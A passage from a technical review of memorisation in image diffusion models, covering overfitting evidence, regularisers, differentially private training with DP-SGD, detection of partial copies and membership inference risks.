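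They found a similar optimum when they trained the network on a range of noise levels without giving it the noise level as an input. Widening the range limited fitting, raising the training loss at the lowest noise level, while the held-out loss at that level first fell and then rose. Moderately limiting fitting improved the held-out loss in these experiments, as opponents of a fixed trade-off between copying and image quality would expect. However, they measured loss and likelihood, and did not report an FID or a memorisation ratio.

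### When overfitting does not reach the images

Kaiser and Kollmann found overfitting that barely shows in the generated images. Their models restored noised training photographs in one step better than noised validation photographs, and this gap grew steadily during training. When Kaiser and Kollmann instead generated images from pure noise and compared them with both sets of photographs by Fréchet distance, the family of measures that includes FID, the gap levelled off.

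To find the cause, Kaiser and Kollmann interrupted generation at noise levels between about 2.2 and 0.6 and had the network finish the image in a single step, as in the restoration test. The difference levelled off again. The two tests now differed only in the noisy image that the network started from, so the noisy images that a model reaches during generation must differ from noised photographs in some way that affects the result. Kaiser and Kollmann could not explain why this preserves generalisation. In a two-dimensional model that they could solve exactly, the perfect denoiser pulled samples sharply towards individual training points, and adding some error to it smoothed out the pull.

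The estimates made during generation still drift towards the training images, though without becoming less similar to the validation images. Longer training, larger models and guidance all reduced the Fréchet distance to both sets but widened the relative gap between them. Kaiser and Kollmann suggest that it may be impossible to improve held-out quality and narrow this gap at the same time.

Part of that widening may come from dividing the gap by the distance to the training set. If the distances to the training and validation sets fall from 10 and 11 to 5 and 6, the gap stays at 1 but the relative gap doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.

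In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for a link between quality and dependence on the training images. They trained models on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Two models that had learned only what the sets have in common would produce the same face. Averaged over pairings of 15 models, the faces grew more alike early in training, then less alike while the held-out loss was still falling. When the held-out loss reached its minimum, the faces from two models could look quite different, and some resembled their nearest training images. The average share of faces that counted as copies under the one-third rule never exceeded 0.1 per cent.

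Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning. A network first learns coarse structure, which is much the same in any sample of faces. Finer features depend more on which faces are in the sample, yet learning them still lowers the held-out loss. They found the same pattern in artificial data for which they could compute the true score, and even in a simple formula with no network or training. On this evidence, the last part of the improvement in held-out loss makes the model depend somewhat on particular images but does not require copying them.

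### How both results can hold

Farghly and colleagues tested networks on noised photographs, while Kaiser and Kollmann also tested them on the noisy images that arise during generation. A network can fit the region around its training images too closely even if generation never passes through that region. This happens in the kernel model in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026), during a long middle phase of training when the network has overfitted but generates no copies. Its images are still poor in this phase, so overfitting can do harm without causing copying.

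The experiments also stopped at different stages. Farghly and colleagues trained on 1,000 photographs until the training loss was as low as they could get it. Kaiser and Kollmann trained their main models on all of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and these had overfitted only partly. A model can plausibly overfit with little visible effect on its images at first, and start copying much later. If so, a regulariser that acts only against the late stage could both reduce copying and improve the held-out loss. One strong enough to remove all dependence on particular images would probably also remove some fine detail.

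### Measuring the trade-off

The gap between training and held-out loss gave an early warning of copying in the experiments with faces. Measuring the gap separately at each noise level is safer, because a single average can hide overfitting that occurs only at intermediate levels.

The held-out loss is still a poor guide to how images look. Marion and Wu point out that guidance makes images look better but worsens the likelihood. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues found a related mismatch in their kernel model. When they ended generation slightly early, a training schedule with a worse held-out loss produced a distribution slightly closer to the true one than the schedule with the best loss at every noise level. Experiments therefore need a measure of fidelity, such as FID, and a separate measure of novelty alongside the loss.

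Even FID needs some care when comparing training and held-out photographs. Kaiser and Kollmann matched the number of photographs in the two reference sets and the share of each class. On ImageNet, they drew 15 random sets of 50,000 training photographs to match the 50,000 validation photographs, and averaged the results. Some of their models, including EDM on CIFAR-10, still scored better against the validation photographs than against the training photographs, which they attributed to chance differences between the sets. The gap between training and validation images can also depend on the features used. When they trained EDM on CIFAR-10 with increasingly fine class labels, the gap grew in a pixel-by-pixel comparison but not in a comparison of image features.

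Testing each method at a single setting gives little evidence of which is better. Suppose one method leaves 10 per cent copies at an FID of 12 and another leaves 2 per cent at an FID of 20. If strengthening the first method can bring it to 2 per cent at an FID of 15, it is the better method, but finding this out requires testing several strengths.

### The regularisers compared

Weight decay cut copying on CIFAR-10 substantially only at strengths that also raised the FID. Dropout lowered the FID on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, but no rate tested in *Spatial Functa* prevented copying without spoiling the images. Baptista and colleagues tested their score penalty only on two-dimensional points, so its effect on photographs is unknown. Score smoothing removed about a sixth of the copies on CIFAR-10 and raised the FID. Training only on masked images removed most exact copies of 1,000 faces but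 raised the FID. Corrupting the same faces only at high noise levels removed slightly more copies and lowered the FID. Giving each image many captions lowered the FID and made the generated images less similar to the training images.

Quality seems to suffer most from methods that act on the whole network or at every noise level, and least from those aimed at the noise levels or captions that lead to copying. This suggests that reducing copying need not make images worse. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies used different datasets, definitions of a copy and reference images for FID.

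None of these studies compared copying across all the methods on one dataset at matched image quality, which would settle the question. Such an experiment would use a dataset small enough for an ordinary model to copy, such as 1,000 or 2,000 photographs, and vary the strength of every method. At many points during training, each run would record FID against a large held-out set, the held-out loss at each noise level, and the number of copies under at least two rules. The ordinary model would serve as the baseline for early stopping, because its checkpoints already give a curve of copying against quality.

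Testing seven methods at six strengths, with two dataset sizes and three random seeds, would take 252 runs. If each run lasted 78,000 steps, as in Gu and colleagues' runs on 1,000 photographs, the total would be about 20 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues needed about 50 hours for two million steps with a small network, so all the runs would take about 500 hours at that speed, and longer with a full-sized EDM model. If quality and copying always rise together, the curves for all seven methods should lie close to the baseline's. A method that separates them would reach the baseline's best FID with clearly fewer copies.

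## Do these methods protect a particular training example?

A regulariser may reduce copying without spoiling the images, but the memorisation ratio is an average over everything a model generates. It does not measure how likely the model is to reproduce a particular photograph, which is what concerns a person whose photograph is in the training set.

A regulariser can lower the memorisation ratio, the share of generated images that are copies of training examples, without protecting a particular example. Suppose a model trained on 50,000 photographs generates 10,000 images, of which 100 are copies, a ratio of 1 per cent. If the copies are spread evenly across the training set, each photograph has about a 1 in 500 chance of appearing. If they come equally from just five photographs, each of those appears 20 times and the others never do. A regulariser that lowers the ratio to 0.2 per cent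 removes 80 of the 100 copies, but if the remaining 20 all show one of the five, that photograph appears as often as before.

Real models copy some training images more than others. Most of the images that Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* occurred at least 100 times in its training set. Repetition is not the only cause. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a heavily memorising model reproduced every training image, but at different rates. They also tested whether the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss on an image bends as the image changes, could warn of memorisation. The average curvature for training images diverged from the average for held-out images when copying began to rise rapidly, but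 the curvature for a single image did not predict how often the model copied it.

Sule and colleagues therefore define memorisation for one image $y$ by comparing models trained with and without it:

$$m(y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\text{with}}(y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\text{without}}(y)\bigr] ,$$

where $p$ is the probability density that a trained model gives to generating $y$. A value of 6.9 means that including the image makes the model about 1,000 times as likely to generate it. Measuring this directly for all of CIFAR-10 would take at least one extra training run per photograph, or 50,000 in total.

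### A limit on one image's influence

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits a closely related quantity for every possible image at once. Take two training sets $Y$ and $Y'$ that differ in a single image, and let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $S$,

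$$\Pr[A(Y)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(Y')\in S]+\delta .$$

The privacy loss $\varepsilon$ limits how much one image can change the probability of any outcome to a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This factor is 2.7 for $\varepsilon=1$ and about 22,000 for $\varepsilon=10$. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures of this limit, and researchers usually set it near or below one divided by the number of training images.

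The outcome can be that the model produces a recognisable copy of a particular photograph within a million attempts. Suppose the chance of this is one in a billion if the photograph is not in the training set, and $\delta$ is 0.00001. If the photograph is included, the chance is at most about 1 in 100,000 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 1 in 31,000 at $\varepsilon=10$. Even a large $\varepsilon$ gives useful protection against copying, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same photograph by coincidence.

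The limit applies to unusual photographs as much as to typical ones. It also holds however many images people generate and whatever prompts they use, because nothing done with the finished model can increase the privacy loss. But the limit is calculated for one training example at a time. If a photograph occurs ten times, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by ten and $\delta$ grows too, so private training still needs a search for duplicates. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a person who appears in ten different photographs.

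### Clipping gradients and adding noise

According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide from 2025, most private diffusion models use a method called DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, give a clear account of it. At each step, training computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ images in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$. It then adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the batch size:

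$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\min\!\Bigl(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Bigr)g_i+\nu\,C\,\xi\right),$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve for each weight and $\nu$ sets the strength of the noise. Clipping ensures that no image can change the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides changes of that size. In a run on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues set $\nu$ to 2.852, so the noise in any one direction was almost three times the largest contribution an image could make.

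Each step still leaks a little information about the images in its batch. Privacy accounting adds up this leakage over the whole run, taking into account how often each image is likely to be in a batch. Engineers usually choose $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps first, then calculate how much noise they need. Longer training requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

The noise makes training much harder because it affects every weight. The MNIST model had 4.2 million weights and was trained on batches of 4,096 images. At each step, the noise vector's length was about $5{,}800\,C$, whereas the sum of the clipped gradients could not exceed $4{,}096\,C$ even if they all pointed the same way. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction each time, while features shared by many images keep pushing the weights in the same direction. A detail found in only one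 image is unlikely to stand out from the noise.

### Why the regularisers set no such limit

Weight decay restrains all the weights, whichever image shaped them, so an image with a strong enough effect can overcome it. In the earlier calculation for a unit that responds to only one image, with 50,000 training images and an activation of 1, an L2 penalty with $\lambda=0.001$ let the unit supply only 4 per cent of the missing detail, which nearly eliminates memorisation. If the activation is 10, the unit supplies 80 per cent, so the same penalty does little to prevent memorisation. Dropout holds back the same share of the detail whatever the activation, so it doesn't limit one image's influence either.

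Masked training images keep their visible pixels unchanged. Adding Gaussian noise once to each image before training comes closer to differential privacy, because no later processing can undo it. However, the noise has to hide the difference between whole photographs, and two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 39 apart in pixel distance. At a noise level of 0.2, someone holding both photographs could tell almost with certainty which one a noisy copy came from. Even at a noise level of 2, the distance is about 20 times the noise, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of more than 200. If the model also trains on clean images at low noise levels, even this weak limit disappears.

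The papers that introduce the two corruption methods do not prove such a limit on one image's influence. In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras and colleagues describe their models as "less likely to memorize individual training samples". They also state that models trained on sufficiently corrupted data do not memorise their training set, but they support this only with experiments. Shah and colleagues call copying "highly unlikely" if the model has not memorised at high noise levels, but they leave this conjecture unproved.

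### What private training does to image quality

Early private diffusion models produced poor pictures. Dockhorn and colleagues reported an FID of 97.7 on CIFAR-10 in 2022, and the samples showed no clear objects. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reached 9.8 at $\varepsilon=10$ by first training a model with 80 million weights on ImageNet without privacy, then fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. They used batches of up to 32,768 images and averaged the gradient over many altered versions of each image before clipping it. Training more often at intermediate noise levels lowered the FID from 11.6 to 9.8.

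Since then, researchers have tried training without public data, fine-tuning fewer weights, and avoiding fine-tuning. The table gives the FIDs of these approaches on CIFAR-10, along with the 2023 result.

| Method | Public data or model | FID, $\varepsilon=1$ | FID, $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD from scratch | none | 206.4 | 110.1 |
| Warm-up on noisy summaries, then DP-SGD | none | 120.4 | 69.0 |
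| DP-SGD on a pre-trained model (2023) | ImageNet | under 26.8 | 9.8 |
| DP-SGD on selected weight matrices | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.1 | 26.6 |
| Selecting generated images, no fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.4 | 10.9 |

The first two rows come from *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Before DP-SGD begins, its warm-up trains the model on blurry averages of many photographs, and then on images that match noisy statistics of the dataset's textures. Because these summaries describe many photographs at once, they use little of the privacy budget. The improvement is large, but an FID of 69 is still much worse than the 1.79 that EDM reaches without differential privacy.

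The last two rows come from *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group. Applying LoRA to all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion made private training collapse, with an FID of 384. Leaving out the network's middle block lowered the FID to 31.3. The group then used noisy gradients to pick the weight matrices that the new images affect most, and trained only those. This gave an FID of 24.6 in one comparison and 26.6 in another, while LoRA without privacy gave 12.9. Selecting the best images from an unmodified public model gave a better FID on CIFAR-10, but it worked less well for data unlike that model's training images, such as retinal scans, where its FID was 104.2, compared with 77.9 for the selected matrices.

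Private fine-tuning is easier on faces. In *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Tsai, Li and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on private faces with LoRA, training about 0.4 per cent as many weights as the full model has. On CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, the FID was 12.0 at $\varepsilon=1$, 9.5 at $\varepsilon=5$ and 8.4 at $\varepsilon=10$. On CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256 pixels, it was 20.0, 18.2 and 17.2. In these experiments, going from $\varepsilon=10$ to $\varepsilon=1$ worsened the images only moderately. The starting model also matters a lot, since the collapse in *DP-SAPF* happened with a similar use of LoRA.

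Another option is to protect only part of each image. One experiment in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) trained a model on 3 million bedroom photographs and treated blurred versions of them as public, so anything still recognisable after blurring had no protection. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, protecting the full images produced severe colour distortion. Protecting only what the blur hid gave sharp images with an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy.

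Private training is hardest on small datasets, where ordinary models copy most. The noise in the averaged gradient is proportional to $\nu C/B$, so it is about 14 times as strong with 300 images in each batch as with 4,096. Someone with only 300 photographs would also have to use all of them at every step to reach a batch of 300, which uses up the privacy budget faster.

The guarantee covers only the private images used in fine-tuning, so a model built on Stable Diffusion can still copy images from Stable Diffusion's own training set. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this set may overlap with their supposedly private data. They compare methods only on the same public model, which makes the comparison fair, but the guarantee still does not hold for photographs already used in pre-training. Public images can also contain personal information. In *From Easy to Hard++*, Gong and colleagues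 give the example of the language model GPT-2, which memorised a man's phone number from public web pages.

### Copies that the tests miss

Without a guarantee, evidence that a photograph is safe comes from searching the model's output for copies, and a search can easily miss them. If a model reproduces the photograph once in a million images, a test of 10,000 images has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing a copy.

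The usual tests also miss partial copies. Suppose a generated image copies a fraction $f$ of a training photograph exactly and fills the rest with unrelated content. Its distance from the source is then about $\sqrt{1-f}$ times its distance from an unrelated photograph. The one-third rule flags the image only if this ratio is below one third, so $f$ must exceed 8/9. An exact copy of a person's face and body that filled half the picture would count as a new image.

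Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, developed a test that separates each image into foreground and background and compares the parts as well as the whole. They generated 2,500 images from 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training images, before and after applying three methods that change the model's weights. Two of these remove parts of the network linked to memorised prompts, and the third uses a fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues supplied. Most of the methods removed more than 90 per cent of the whole-image copies and most of the copied backgrounds, but copied foregrounds persisted. Copied foregrounds are often more serious because they are more likely to show a person or a protected design.

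Di and colleagues found that SSCD, the network that many copying tests use, separated whole-image copies from new images almost perfectly. It was less reliable at telling whole-image copies from partial ones, and it could miss a nearly identical picture if a small region differed. They also found that a single prompt could lead to copies of many training images, up to 17 in a test of 20 images per prompt. Checking a prompt's output only against the image originally captioned with that prompt would miss the other copies.

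They did not test weight decay, dropout or image corruption, so it is not known whether those methods also leave partial copies. Stable Diffusion 3 copied little when given the same prompts, but it may have memorised different images. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding DoRI*, note that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only such model with a large public list of memorised prompts, so comparable tests of newer models are not yet possible. They also found that memorised images can remain in a model after the weights linked to them are pruned.

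### Finding out whether a model trained on an image

A model can reveal something about a training image without copying it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has an image tries to find out whether it was in the training set. This can be harmful. For example, if a model was trained only on scans from cancer patients, knowing that a person's scan was among them reveals the diagnosis.

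A simple attack adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and measures the error. Because models tend to restore their training images slightly better than unseen ones, as Kaiser and Kollmann found, a small error suggests that the image was in the training set. Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, studied this gap in flow matching, which trains on mixtures $(1-\lambda)\times\text{noise}+\lambda\times\text{data}$. The gap was small near pure noise and near clean data, and largest in between. For bell-curve data with variance $s^2$ and noise of variance 1, they show that a linear model has its largest gap at

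$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+s^2} ,$$

which is an equal mixture when the data and the noise have the same variance. In that model, the gap also shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. A large dataset therefore weakens the signal but does not remove it.

Early stopping does not remove the gap either. Sesmat and colleagues found that it grew during training while the usual validation measures remained stable. The model was still getting better on unseen data, which hid that it was also fitting the peculiarities of its training examples. As a proof of concept, they trained a small classifier on the errors at many values of $\lambda$ to pick out the training examples in a collection of piano music.

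None of the experiments on weight decay, dropout or corrupted data in the earlier sections measured membership inference, so they do not show whether these methods reduce it. A regulariser that narrows the gap between training and held-out loss should plausibly make membership inference harder. A lower copying rate alone is weak evidence that it has become harder, because the gap can grow while the model still produces no copies.

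Differential privacy does limit membership inference, but much less at $\varepsilon=10$ than at $\varepsilon=1$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who is initially 50 per cent sure that an image was in the training set can become at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ sure, which is 73 per cent at $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.995 per cent at $\varepsilon=10$. Real attacks may fall well short of this limit, but many of the best image results use $\varepsilon=10$, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing about membership. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found in a theoretical analysis that, under differential privacy, diffusion models are more exposed to membership inference than generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.
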